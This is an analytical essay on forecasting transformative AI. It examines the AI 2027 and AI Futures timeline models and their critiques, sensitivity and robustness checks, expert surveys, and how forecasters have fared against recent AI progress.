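The simpler of its two versions extended METR's time horizons at an 80% success rate, starting from 15 minutes. Each forecaster estimated the time horizon that a superhuman coder would need. Nikola Jurkovic's central estimate was a month and a half, while Eli Lifland's was ten years. They expected the first doubling to take about 4.5 months. They gave a 45% chance to exponential growth, in which every doubling takes equally long, 45% to "superexponential" growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, and 10% to slower growth.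 The model then moved the dates earlier to account for AI systems speeding up AI research.

The superexponential curve has an odd property. The time needed for an endless series of doublings is

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months

The time horizon therefore becomes infinite in less than four years, whatever its starting value. The table shows that the other inputs matter little under this curve. The table leaves out any speed-up from AI research and counts 2,000 hours as a working year.

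| Starting time horizon | Time horizon needed | Exponential growth | Superexponential growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 1.5 months | 3.7 years | 2.4 years |
| 15 minutes | 10 years | 6.1 years | 3.1 years |
| 15 nanoseconds | 10 years | 19.5 years | 3.7 years |

In June 2025 titotal, a pseudonymous computational physicist, pointed out this problem in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. A Reddit user had run the full simulation with a starting time horizon of 15 nanoseconds. The median date for a superhuman coder moved to 2035 because the simulation also used other curves, but the most likely date was still mid-2026.

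In the forecasters' *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, published that December, Lifland defends the curve by arguing that anyone who lowers the starting time horizon should also lengthen the first doubling, because how easily the time horizon doubles depends on how capable AI systems already are. That is a fair answer to the 15-nanosecond test. It also means the date depends almost entirely on two numbers, the length of the current doubling and the rate at which doublings get shorter. The original model fixed the second number at 10%, with no allowance for uncertainty.

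### Several curves through the same data

METR's data could not determine that rate. Only 11 data points were available, and titotal fitted two faster-than-exponential curves to them, each with three adjustable parameters. The curves matched the data about equally well, but by 2030 one gave an infinite time horizon and the other a horizon of a few months.

The critique then gives six curves that someone could defend, none of which titotal endorses.

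| Assumption about growth | Reaches 1.5 months | Reaches 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 20% less time | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
| *AI 2027*'s superexponential curve, with Jurkovic's estimates | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
| Exponential, at the 2024–2025 rate | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
| Gradually speeding up, fitted to all the data | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
| Exponential, at METR's long-run rate | 2031 | 2035 |
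| Levels off at 10 hours | Never | Never |

No AI model had reached a time horizon of a month and a half by mid-2026, so the first two rows were wrong, at least with those settings. The other rows were still possible when titotal wrote, and each is internally consistent. The forecasters said they liked this part of the critique and that it would have fitted well on their own blog.

### What the forecasters conceded and defended

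One of titotal's checks found a contradiction. It was a backcast, which runs a model backwards to see whether it reproduces the past. When titotal ran the model back to 2022, it implied that AI assistance had made progress about 66% faster by early 2025, but Jurkovic's own estimate was between 3% and 30%.

The forecasters traced this to a bug. They had estimated that AI was speeding up research by a factor of 1.1 and that a superhuman coder would raise this to 8.5. They intended the model to give a factor of about 1.9 halfway to a superhuman coder, but the code gave about 3.1. Correcting this delayed the median date by nine months. Together, all the corrections prompted by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, and a few of the forecasters' own moved Lifland's median from August 2027 to November 2029. They also lowered the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55%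 to about 30%.

They also agreed that a graph they had circulated did not come from the model, and that one part of their second, more complicated version served little purpose. In that part, they fitted a curve to scores on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, to predict when AI systems would reach 1.5, their estimate of the best human score. The simulation didn't use the curve, because each forecaster entered a date by judgement. They had also assumed that scores would level off at about 2.0, and reported that changing this limit made little difference, but they had tried only limits between 1.75 and 2.25. As titotal pointed out, AI would never reach the target if the limit were 1.4.

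The forecasters still include superexponential growth and now think they should have given it a probability above 45%, for two reasons. First, an AI system that was better than people at coding tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, which exponential growth can never reach. Second, long tasks rely heavily on general skills such as planning and correcting mistakes, so extending the time horizon from 1,000 years to 2,000 should be easier than extending it from one minute to two.

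Both are theoretical arguments that growth will speed up eventually. Neither shows that the speedup has already begun or that each doubling should take 10% less time. Lifland expects the effect to become substantial only when time horizons reach weeks or months, and he thinks the curve is too aggressive at short horizons. He kept it because he couldn't find a better one that was equally simple.

In *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, Zvi thinks much of the dispute is about how closely a model has to match past data, and that titotal sometimes demands too close a match. A looser standard would be reasonable if the data were one check among several, but the shape of the model's curve had little other support, so a poor match mattered more than usual.

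The forecasters also argue that intuition combined with a model is better than intuition alone. This is a convincing reason to publish the model, but not to believe its dates. Someone who distrusts superexponential growth can set its probability to about zero in the published code, as *The practical value of flawed models* describes, but could not adjust a hunch this way.

### The AI Futures Model

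In December 2025 the forecasters replaced the old model with a new one, described in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). The new model's main measure of progress is effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better methods. The model has three stages.

1. **Coding.** The model extends METR's time horizons to estimate how much effective compute an automated coder would need. It then works out when a company will have that much, allowing for changes in the growth of computing power and staff and for help from AI.

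2. **Research taste.** This is skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. As coding becomes automatic, research speeds up and AI systems develop better taste, until they match the best human researcher.

3. **Self-improvement.** AI systems do all the research, and the model calculates how quickly they improve. With Lifland's median settings, better taste alone would not keep progress accelerating, because each doubling of research speed would take 20% longer than the last. In 38% of simulations, though, the doublings got faster.

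With Lifland's settings and superexponential growth, the old model predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027 and the new one predicted December 2031. About two of the five extra years came from assuming that AI would speed up research less before it could do all the coding. Slower growth in computing power and staff added about a year, the need for computing power to run experiments added about another, and revised estimates of other inputs added roughly one more. The AI Futures Project says that improving the model changed its views more than new data did.

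The new model still depended on a guess about which time horizon an automated coder would need. In December, Daniel Kokotajlo asked whether a horizon of one month at 80% success would be enough or whether the coder would need a horizon of 100 years. If growth is exponential with a doubling time of four months, that difference shifts the forecast date by about three and a half years. The AI Futures Project reports that in early 2026 he reduced his own requirement from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At the same doubling time, this brings the date forward by about six months. One year may be the right requirement, but no measurement established it.

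The shape of the growth curve matters even more. Switching from superexponential to exponential growth pushed Kokotajlo's forecast date for an automated coder five years later, to 2034. Thomas Kwa, in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), reports that changing the number that controls this shape could move the forecast date from 2028 to 2049.

In August 2026 the forecasters added two ways to estimate the effective compute an automated coder would need. One uses AI companies' revenue and the other uses coding uplift, which is how many times faster programmers work with AI. They also published a simpler calculation that assumes the gain from AI, uplift minus 1, grows exponentially:

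months remaining = doubling time × log₂[(uplift needed − 1) ÷ (uplift now − 1)]

Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2 and would need to reach 20, and that the gain (uplift minus 1) was doubling every 5 months. This gives 5 × log₂(19), or about 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in May 2028. If uplift were only 1.04, roughly his lower bound, the same formula would give the spring of 2030. With an uplift of 4 and a doubling time of 3.5 months, both of which he considered based on surveys of Anthropic's staff, it would give about May 2027.

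The forecasters shared a model, but their forecasts still differed substantially. After using their judgement to adjust the model's results, Lifland and colleagues gave median dates for an automated coder of November 2027 (Kokotajlo), January 2029 (Brendan Halstead) and January 2030 (Lifland). Kokotajlo gave a 10% chance that it would arrive after April 2030, while Lifland gave a 10% chance that it would arrive after October 2070.

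### A chain of ten steps

An equally consistent model can make an event look very unlikely. Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders built one in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), an entry in an Open Philanthropy essay contest. They defined transformative AGI as AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less, which is a higher bar than transformative AI as defined by its effects. They listed ten steps that would all have to happen by 2043 and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones had happened.

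| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Someone invents the necessary algorithms | 60% |
| Someone finds a way for AGI to learn faster than people | 40% |
| Running AGI costs less than $25 for an hour of human-equivalent work | 16% |
| Companies build cheap, good robots in large numbers | 60% |
| Companies massively expand production of chips and power | 46% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% |
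| Delays caused by AI itself do not derail it | 90% |
| Wars do not derail it | 70% |
| Pandemics do not derail it | 90% |
| Severe depressions do not derail it | 95% |

Multiplying the ten figures gives 0.4%. The arithmetic is correct, but the result can still be far too low for three reasons.

A list of necessary steps may leave out other routes. AGI might not need to learn faster than people, for example, if companies could copy a system that had learned a job slowly. Robots are necessary for AI to do nearly all valuable tasks, but AI could speed up science enough to transform the world before robots were cheap. The 0.4% is therefore not an estimate of the probability of transformative AI in that broader sense.

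The steps are also likely to succeed or fail together. Suppose AI progress is equally likely to be easy or hard, and each of five steps has a 90% chance of success if progress is easy and a 30% chance if it is hard. Each step considered alone then has a 60% chance, and multiplying the five chances gives 8%. The true chance that all five succeed is about 30%, because success at the early steps is evidence that progress is easy, which makes the later steps more likely to succeed.

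Conditional probabilities solve this problem if people estimate them properly. In the same example, the correct sequence is 60%, 75%, 84%, 88% and 89%. But people find it hard to imagine a world in which several difficult things have already gone right, and they tend to estimate for the world they know. Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this mistake the multiple-stage fallacy. In August 2015 Nate Silver, the founder of FiveThirtyEight, wrote that Donald Trump would have to survive six stages to win the Republican nomination. A 50% chance at each stage gave an overall chance of about 2%. Trump won the nomination. A single outcome can't prove that 2% was wrong, but a candidate who had survived four stages clearly had a better than even chance at the fifth.

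Allyn-Feuer and Sanders reply that they did make each estimate conditional on the earlier steps, and that nearly all the steps follow from the high bar set by the contest. They also argue that getting above 1% requires unreasonably high probabilities. This last claim is doubtful, because halving the chance of failure at every step, so that 60% becomes 80% and 16% becomes 58%, raises the total to 12%. No single step can have this effect. Even if cheap AGI, the least likely step, were certain, the total would rise only to 2.5%. But if Allyn-Feuer and Sanders were too pessimistic about AI progress in general, many of their estimates would be too low at once.

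The chain also depends on the cost estimate behind its lowest figure, the 16% for the third step. In the forecasters' response to titotal, Kokotajlo criticises an analysis by Sanders, apparently this one, for assuming that running transformative AI would take 8 to 10 orders of magnitude more computing power than running GPT-4. He thought this was far too much. If he was right, the third step was much likelier than 16%, and checking the multiplication would not have revealed this.

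A useful check is to multiply the steps' probabilities in groups. The last five steps together imply a 62% chance that regulation, AI-caused delays, war, pandemics or depression would prevent transformative AGI by 2043, even if the technical work succeeded. A forecaster who would have put that chance at 30% if asked directly should reconsider either that answer or the separate estimates.

### Allowing for a flawed argument

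A probability as low as 0.4% assumes that the argument behind it is sound. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg explain how to allow for mistakes in *Probing the Improbable* (2010), which they wrote partly in response to safety studies of a particle collider:

P(event) = P(event if the argument is sound) × P(argument is sound) + P(event if it is flawed) × P(argument is flawed)

Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 10% chance that the ten-step argument is flawed, and that transformative AGI by 2043 would have a 30% chance in that case. Combining this with the argument's estimate of 0.4% gives a corrected probability of 0.9 × 0.4% + 0.1 × 30%, or about 3.4%. Nearly all of that comes from the possibility of a flaw, so refining the ten estimates further would hardly change it. The result depends mostly on how likely a flaw is and what probability someone should assign without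 the argument. If that second probability were 5% instead of 30%, the total would be about 0.9%.

Mistakes of this kind can be large even when experts calculate carefully. In 1954, American physicists expected a nuclear test at Bikini Atoll to release the energy of about 6 million tons of TNT. It released the energy of 15 million tons because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute almost nothing.

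The same correction applies to high probabilities. Halstead thought the AI Futures Model's probabilities for an automated coder, 70% by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035, were overconfident, so he reduced them to 60% and 80%. The formula gives these figures if the model has a 20% chance of being badly wrong and the probabilities in that case are 20% and 40%. A forecast near 50% changes much less, since errors in the argument could push it either way.

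### Testing the inputs and the structure

Sensitivity analysis changes a model's inputs to see how far the result moves. METR's simpler model shows how this works. It has 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model, and it leaves out time horizons altogether. If AI can do a fraction f of the tasks in AI research almost instantly, people have to do only the rest, so

speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − f)

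In the model, research goes twice as fast when AI can do half the tasks and ten times as fast when it can do 90%. Faster research makes software more efficient, which lets AI do more of the tasks. The median simulation reached 99% automation in 2032.

METR found that the inputs that mattered most were how quickly software improvements become harder to find and how much more capable AI has to become to automate more of the work. The division of research inputs between labour and computing power made little difference, because both grow quickly in the model. Researchers can use these findings to decide what to measure next, but they don't show that the model is right. The analysis covers only the values Kwa considered plausible, which he describes as educated guesses, and it uses the same equations throughout.

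Robustness analysis changes the equations as well. The biologist Richard Levins argued in 1966 that if several models simplify the world in different ways and still agree, their shared result probably doesn't come from any one simplification. Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober later objected that models can agree and still all be false.

The philosopher Michael Weisberg answered this in *Robustness Analysis* (2006) by asking what the agreeing models have in common. For example, many models of predators and prey imply that a poison that kills both will increase the prey's share of the total population. In all of these models, predators depend on prey for food and prey die mainly from predators. The agreement supports the claim that if animals are related in this way and nothing else interferes, such a poison will increase the prey's share. Someone still has to observe whether real animals are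 related in this way.

Elisabeth Lloyd has argued that agreement among climate models can be good evidence for a core assumption they share. The models treat clouds and particle pollution differently, but they all include warming from greenhouse gases and reproduce much of the observed climate. Laboratory measurements of carbon dioxide can test the assumption that greenhouse gases cause warming, which agreement among the models can't do by itself. Without such evidence, agreement supports a result only to the extent that the models reach it from different assumptions.

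By this standard, METR's result is useful because it shows that forecasts for the early 2030s don't require superexponential growth or a guess about which time horizon is enough. Kwa goes further, claiming that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it. This is a conditional claim of the kind Weisberg described, and it depends on assumptions that the two models share. Both models connect effective compute to the share of research that AI can do. METR also took some parameter values from other forecasting models and roughly copied the AI Futures Model's projection of computing growth after 2030. An error in any shared assumption or value would affect both models' dates.

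The three ways of estimating when an automated coder will arrive, which use time horizons, uplift and revenue, are even less independent. The AI Futures Project was surprised that they gave such similar dates, and the agreement made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. But all three use the same underlying model, and the same people chose the inputs, including the time horizon and revenue that would correspond to an automated coder. The forecasters tried not to look at the results while choosing, although Lifland had seen the output of the simplified uplift model. They acknowledge they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. The agreement is some evidence that the forecasters' opinions are consistent with each other, but much weaker evidence about when an automated coder will arrive.

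### Why a detailed scenario feels more likely

Internal consistency also makes stories persuasive. In 1982 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would then break off relations. The second group's average estimate was about three times as high, although an invasion followed by a break in relations can't be more likely than a break alone. The invasion explained why relations might break down, which made the sequence easier to believe.

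*AI 2027* describes events month by month, with named companies, a stolen AI model and arguments inside the government. If a scenario has 20 such details and each has a 90% chance given the ones before it, the whole scenario has a 12% chance. A reader who finds *AI 2027* plausible could easily assign its main claim, a superhuman coder in 2027, a higher probability than the evidence supports.

Its writers compare it to a war game, which can prepare people for a conflict without predicting how it will unfold. Detail is useful for that kind of preparation. Describing each month also forces writers to notice contradictions, such as a company running more chips than anyone could have made. Estimating the probability of the main claim, though, requires setting the story aside and considering every other way the claim could come true or fail.

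A detailed list of obstacles can mislead people in the other direction. Tversky and Derek Koehler found that people generally judge an event more likely when they see it divided into specific possibilities. People who read separately about war, pandemics and depressions can therefore think a delay more likely than if they were asked only whether something outside AI research will cause one.

### A checklist for models

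1. Run the model with extreme inputs. Try a starting value that is absurdly low or a target that is absurdly high, and see whether the date responds sensibly. If it hardly moves, find the assumption that is fixing it. For a chain of probabilities, change all the estimates together as well as one at a time.

2. Replace the form of the curve with another that fits the data about equally well. If exponential growth and growth that levels off give dates decades apart, the forecast needs evidence for its choice of curve, and its range of dates should include the alternatives.

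3. Run the model on past data, starting from an earlier year and using only what people knew then. A serious mismatch needs an explanation. For some models this test is barely possible: Kwa thinks it is probably not feasible for his, because AI did very little of the work of AI research before 2025.

4. When several models agree, list the assumptions, data and people they have in common. Change or remove each shared assumption in turn. If the agreement disappears without one of them, look for direct evidence for that assumption, and don't count the models as separate votes for the date.

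## Weighing expert judgement and forecasting records

Nobody has measured how long a time horizon an automated coder would need, so the AI Futures Project's forecasters used their own judgement. Almost every forecast of transformative AI involves a guess of this kind, and readers have to decide whose guesses to trust. Psychologists who study expertise have found that the reliability of a judgement depends more on the task than on the person making it, so credentials are a limited guide.

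### When experts are reliable

The psychologist James Shanteau compared occupations whose experts perform well, such as weather forecasting and livestock judging, with others whose experts perform badly, such as stockbroking. Armstrong and colleagues reproduce his list of the conditions that distinguish the two groups. Experts tend to do well when they face the same task repeatedly, the situation is stable and fairly predictable, and they can break the problem into parts and analyse it objectively. They do badly at unique problems, at predicting behaviour, and when they disagree about what they are looking at.

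Quick feedback is especially important. In *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, Kahneman contrasts anaesthetists, who soon see the effects of what they do, with radiologists, who seldom find out whether a diagnosis was right. Both train for years, but anaesthetists get many more chances to learn from their mistakes.

Forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive meet almost none of Shanteau's conditions. A researcher who predicted in 1990 that human-level AI would arrive by 2020 had to wait thirty years for feedback on a single forecast. Armstrong and his co-authors found that such predictions clearly meet only the condition that people expect some of them to be wrong.

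Experts can improve their chances of an accurate forecast by predicting things like next year's price of computing or next year's test scores, then combining these predictions in a model. They would get feedback on the individual predictions within months. Armstrong and colleagues cite research from other fields in which a simple model designed by experts predicted better than the experts did.

It is also unclear whose expertise is relevant. Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that people who disagree about whether AGI would transform society mostly disagree about history and how technology changes. An AI researcher may know a lot about training models but very little about how quickly hospitals reorganise. Historians can also forecast badly. In 1909 Henry Adams, who had noticed that coal extraction kept doubling, predicted that the pace of progress would resemble "a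 straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

### The record up to 2012

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute collected 257 predictions about AI from 1950 to 2012, and Armstrong and Sotala analysed the 95 that gave a date for its arrival. The dates showed no sign of converging. Even excluding dates after 2100, the standard deviation was 26 years. More than a third of the dates fell 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made, and the predictions that had already failed looked much like those whose dates had not yet passed.

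Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' dates were indistinguishable from other people's. Katja Grace of AI Impacts wrote in 2016 that this finding came from a misread spreadsheet column, and that Armstrong and Sotala agreed. The wide spread of dates doesn't depend on that comparison, so it still shows that many of these people must have been wrong. It is weaker evidence about forecasters today, who have measurements of AI progress that nobody had in 1970.

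Two cases from the 1950s and 1960s show how hard it is to pick the right expert. John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon organised the 1956 Dartmouth conference. Some of them had built working computers or programming languages, which gave them direct feedback about what machines could do, but they still badly underestimated how hard it would be to make machines use language and form concepts. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher with no background in AI, compared the field to alchemy in 1965 and correctly predicted that its early successes would lead to grand claims, unexpected difficulties and disappointment.

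Anyone choosing between them on credentials would have chosen wrongly. But people remember these two cases because the outcome was surprising, so they can't show that outsiders usually do better. Armstrong and colleagues recommend ignoring an outsider's reputation and judging only the argument. Dreyfus would have done fairly well on that test, because he gave specific reasons, such as the ambiguity of ordinary language and its dependence on context.

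### Surveys of AI researchers

Since 2016, AI Impacts has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences and in leading journals. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) describes the method. AI Impacts asked researchers when "high-level machine intelligence" would be feasible, meaning that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It also asked when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply. The table gives the year by which the combined answers put the chance of each at 50%.

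| Survey | Respondents | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

AI Impacts did not publish the last set of answers until September 2026, in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The Hungarian news site Portfolio reports in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) that the organisers wrote to 19,874 addresses and that about 10% of recipients replied. Staff at the leading AI companies were probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less of their research.

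A low response rate matters if the people who reply have different views from those who don't. AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains that the organisers paid respondents, sent many reminders and kept the topic vague in the invitation. In 2023 they found that most groups of researchers had responded at similar rates. That check could not detect people who refused because of their opinions. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes one of them, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American AI society. He declined after reading the questions because he thought many took the perspective of people worried about extinction.

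The gap between tasks and occupations is a bigger problem. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that could do every task could also do every occupation. The date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks, yet in every survey it has been more than fifty years later. Neither question was about adoption, and Grace and colleagues say they do not know what causes the gap. They note that respondents had to consider several specific jobs, including one they expected to be among the last to be automated, before giving a date for all occupations.

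Other changes in wording also affected the answers. In 2023, half the respondents gave the year by which they expected a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence, and their answers put it 17 years away. The other half gave probabilities for fixed years, and their answers put it 34 years away. The combined figure also depends on choices made after the survey. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that analysts have to fit a curve to each person's answers and then combine the curves. If three people give 10%, 20% and 90% for the same year, their mean is 40% but their median is 20%.

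Most respondents probably work out a date only when asked, and the question affects what they think about. So 2042 should not be quoted without 2098, and neither date deserves much weight. The changes between surveys are more informative, because the wording stayed nearly the same. Both dates have moved earlier since 2022, which suggests that researchers really did come to expect faster progress.

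Definitions can change the answers at least as much. The Romanian site Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports a survey of 103 researchers by the publication Cybernews in October 2026. The survey defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-educated person, and 22% said that it already existed. This result can't be compared with the AI Impacts dates because the survey had so few respondents and used a much less demanding definition.

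### Scoring a probability

Surveys measure what people believe, but not how well they forecast. Measuring that requires comparing their probabilities with what happened. A forecaster is well calibrated if, for instance, about 70% of the events to which she gives a 70% chance do happen. Calibration isn't enough, because someone in a city where it rains on 30% of days could be perfectly calibrated by forecasting a 30% chance of rain every day. A useful forecaster also gives rain a higher probability on the days when it does rain.

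The Brier score rewards both qualities. For a yes-or-no question it is

(probability given − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0, the worst is 1, and answering 50% always scores 0.25. On average, people get the best score by stating what they really believe.

In 2022 a group of superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. It did so in July 2025, so their Brier score was (0.023 − 1)², or 0.95. Experts had given 8.6% and scored 0.84. Both are close to 1, the worst possible score, but one bad score does not prove bad calibration. Suppose a forecaster gives 2.3% to each of 43 unrelated events and one of them happens. She is almost perfectly calibrated, and her average score is 0.02. Testing whether a forecaster is overconfident requires many questions whose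 outcomes do not all depend on the same thing.

### The 2022 tournament

Those forecasts came from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), whose figures for spending and computing Hadshar later put into Cotra's model. In *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, Hadshar describes how 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent four months working in teams, making forecasts and trying to persuade one another. The organisers offered rewards for accuracy and for good written arguments. On long-range questions they used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other skilled forecasters will say. This gives participants a reason to think carefully, but it rewards agreement with informed opinion rather than with an outcome that is still decades away.

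The superforecasters' median date for "advanced AI" was 2060, and the experts' was 2046. The fairly modest definition included passing a two-hour Turing test against a determined questioner, answering expert questions, solving interview-level programming problems and learning an old Atari game quickly. Only nine of the experts who answered specialised in AI, and the spread of those nine experts' dates grew by about a third over four months of debate.

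The follow-up survey in which superforecasters gave transformative AI a 3.75% chance by 2070 also revealed contradictions. They gave the same event, growth in world output of more than 15% in a year, only a 3% chance by 2100. The AI specialists gave it a 15% chance by 2070 and 5% by 2100. An event can't be more likely by 2070 than by 2100, so even people with excellent records did not have consistent views on economic transformation.

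The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports results for the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions whose outcomes were known by 2025. On four measures of AI progress, both groups of forecasters had expected much less progress than occurred.

| Result | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
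|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

These results favour the experts, but how strongly depends on whether the four results are independent. If they were, multiplying the probabilities would give the experts' view an advantage of about 65 to 1. But one advance in language models could have produced all four. If they always occurred together, the advantage would be the ratio for the least likely result, which is less than 4 to 1. The actual advantage is between these two figures, and probably closer to the lower one, because the same models improved on all these tests.

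The experts had no such advantage on climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts also overestimated how much carbon dioxide companies would capture from the air, by more than the superforecasters did. One explanation is that experts tend to expect rapid progress in their own fields, which made their forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for climate technology.

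Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a lot, but it still did not clearly beat extending the trend. Forecasters should therefore have a good reason to depart from a trend on judgement alone.

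### The expert panel

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which asks experts, superforecasters and members of the public new questions every month. The panel can give people feedback much faster than a single tournament. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that disagreement between experts and the uncertainty each expert expressed contributed about equally to the variation in forecasts. Averaging the forecasts smooths out the disagreement but doesn't remove the uncertainty that nearly all the experts share.

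In the spring 2026 survey that produced the panel's AGI dates, the Forecasting Research Institute also asked how large AI's impact would be by 2040, using a scale devised by Nate Silver. On average, experts gave a 24% chance of an impact like that of agriculture and an 11% chance of an even larger one. Together, these imply a 35% chance of something close to transformative AI by 2040, whereas the experts' answers on AGI implied only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. The two can be consistent if AI could transform the world without meeting the panel's strict definition of AGI. Superforecasters gave almost the same answers about impact.

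The panellists' forecasts of METR's time horizon are easier to check. When the survey opened in April, the longest time horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. The median expert did not expect the time horizon to reach eight hours until 2030. Together, these forecasts imply that the time horizon would double about every seven months until December and then take more than two years to double again. The medians may come from different people, but anyone who held both views would need to explain the sudden slowdown.

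### How recent forecasts fared

The most recent comparison, Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), examines forecasts made over the previous 18 months, including his own as a member of the panel. Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts did somewhat better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. He thinks people would have done well to assume that whatever the leaders promised within six months would take six to eighteen.

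Todd forecast that AI would score 32% on the FrontierMath test by the end of 2026, higher than most forecasts, but it scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies had passed $100 billion by July. Todd's own revenue forecast was $225 billion, though, and he thinks it may prove too high.

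The timing of his comparison exaggerates the pattern. By October 2026, AI had already passed some forecasts for the end of the year, so those were clearly too low, but nobody could yet be sure that a forecast was too high because two months remained. The choice of questions matters too, because forecasters like to ask about benchmarks, which give clear answers, and AI companies work hardest on what benchmarks measure.

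Company leaders' forecasts are often too vague to score. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicting AI "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027, and reports Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be more intelligent than any single human by the end of 2025. Neither man gave a test for deciding whether his prediction had come true. Musk's date passed without general agreement that his had, but a supporter could still claim success by choosing an easy definition.

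One of Todd's most striking examples is still unconfirmed. In the December 2024 survey, researchers' median date for AI solving a famous open problem in mathematics was about 2054. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that its AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million-dollar prize. Todd himself had given AI a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027. Mathematicians may take years to check the proof, and until they do, forecasters should give this result less weight than a confirmed one.

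*AI 2027* made much more detailed predictions. Todd cites an assessment on the AI Futures Project's blog, which found that events have moved 70–90% as fast as in the scenario. At that pace, the real world would have fallen two to five months behind over the 17 months from April 2025 to September 2026. The scenario's revenue forecast was too low. It had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. The scenario does much worse on other measures. For example, Naam compared it with real work at OpenAI and Google and found its time horizons more than a hundred times too long.

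If progress continued at 70–90% of the scenario's pace, the superhuman coder that the scenario places in March 2027 would arrive between about May 2027 and January 2028. But the scenario's most unusual claims concern what happens after AI takes over AI research. Someone who expected the trends of early 2025 to continue would have predicted many of the same events up to now, so the good grade is weak evidence for those later claims. The forecasters also graded their own work and have an interest in a good result, although anyone can compare the published scenario with events.

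### From short-range accuracy to long-range trust

The 2022 tournament gives little support for adopting the most accurate recent forecaster's date for transformative AI. The organisers compared people's accuracy on the 38 settled questions with their views about existential risks by 2100, and found correlations close to zero. The most accurate forecasters held much the same range of views as the least accurate.

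Studies of long-range forecasts are rare because researchers have to wait decades for the outcomes. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock et al., 2023) checked forecasts that experts made in 1988 and 1997, some covering 25 years. Specialists beat well-informed generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. Accuracy fell faster over time on the topics where specialists had no advantage at short range.

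A good short-range record can be a reason to trust someone's longer forecasts on the same topic. But Tetlock and his co-authors deliberately chose topics that change slowly, such as the spread of nuclear weapons, which few countries acquire in any decade. Progress in AI is much less stable, and a forecast of transformative AI also covers topics on which the forecaster may have no record.

Forecasters who underestimate benchmark scores do not necessarily underestimate economic change. A superforecaster might be wrong about how fast models improve but right that firms take decades to reorganise. Most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. But Todd, who expected rapid progress, predicted the same, so the result does not favour either side.

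Some smaller economic measures rose faster than expected. Panel members thought AI would assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was 5.7%. Revenue also beat most forecasts. These are reasons to expect somewhat faster adoption, but $100 billion is only about a thousandth of the world's annual output, whereas 15% growth in that output would add roughly $17 trillion in a year.

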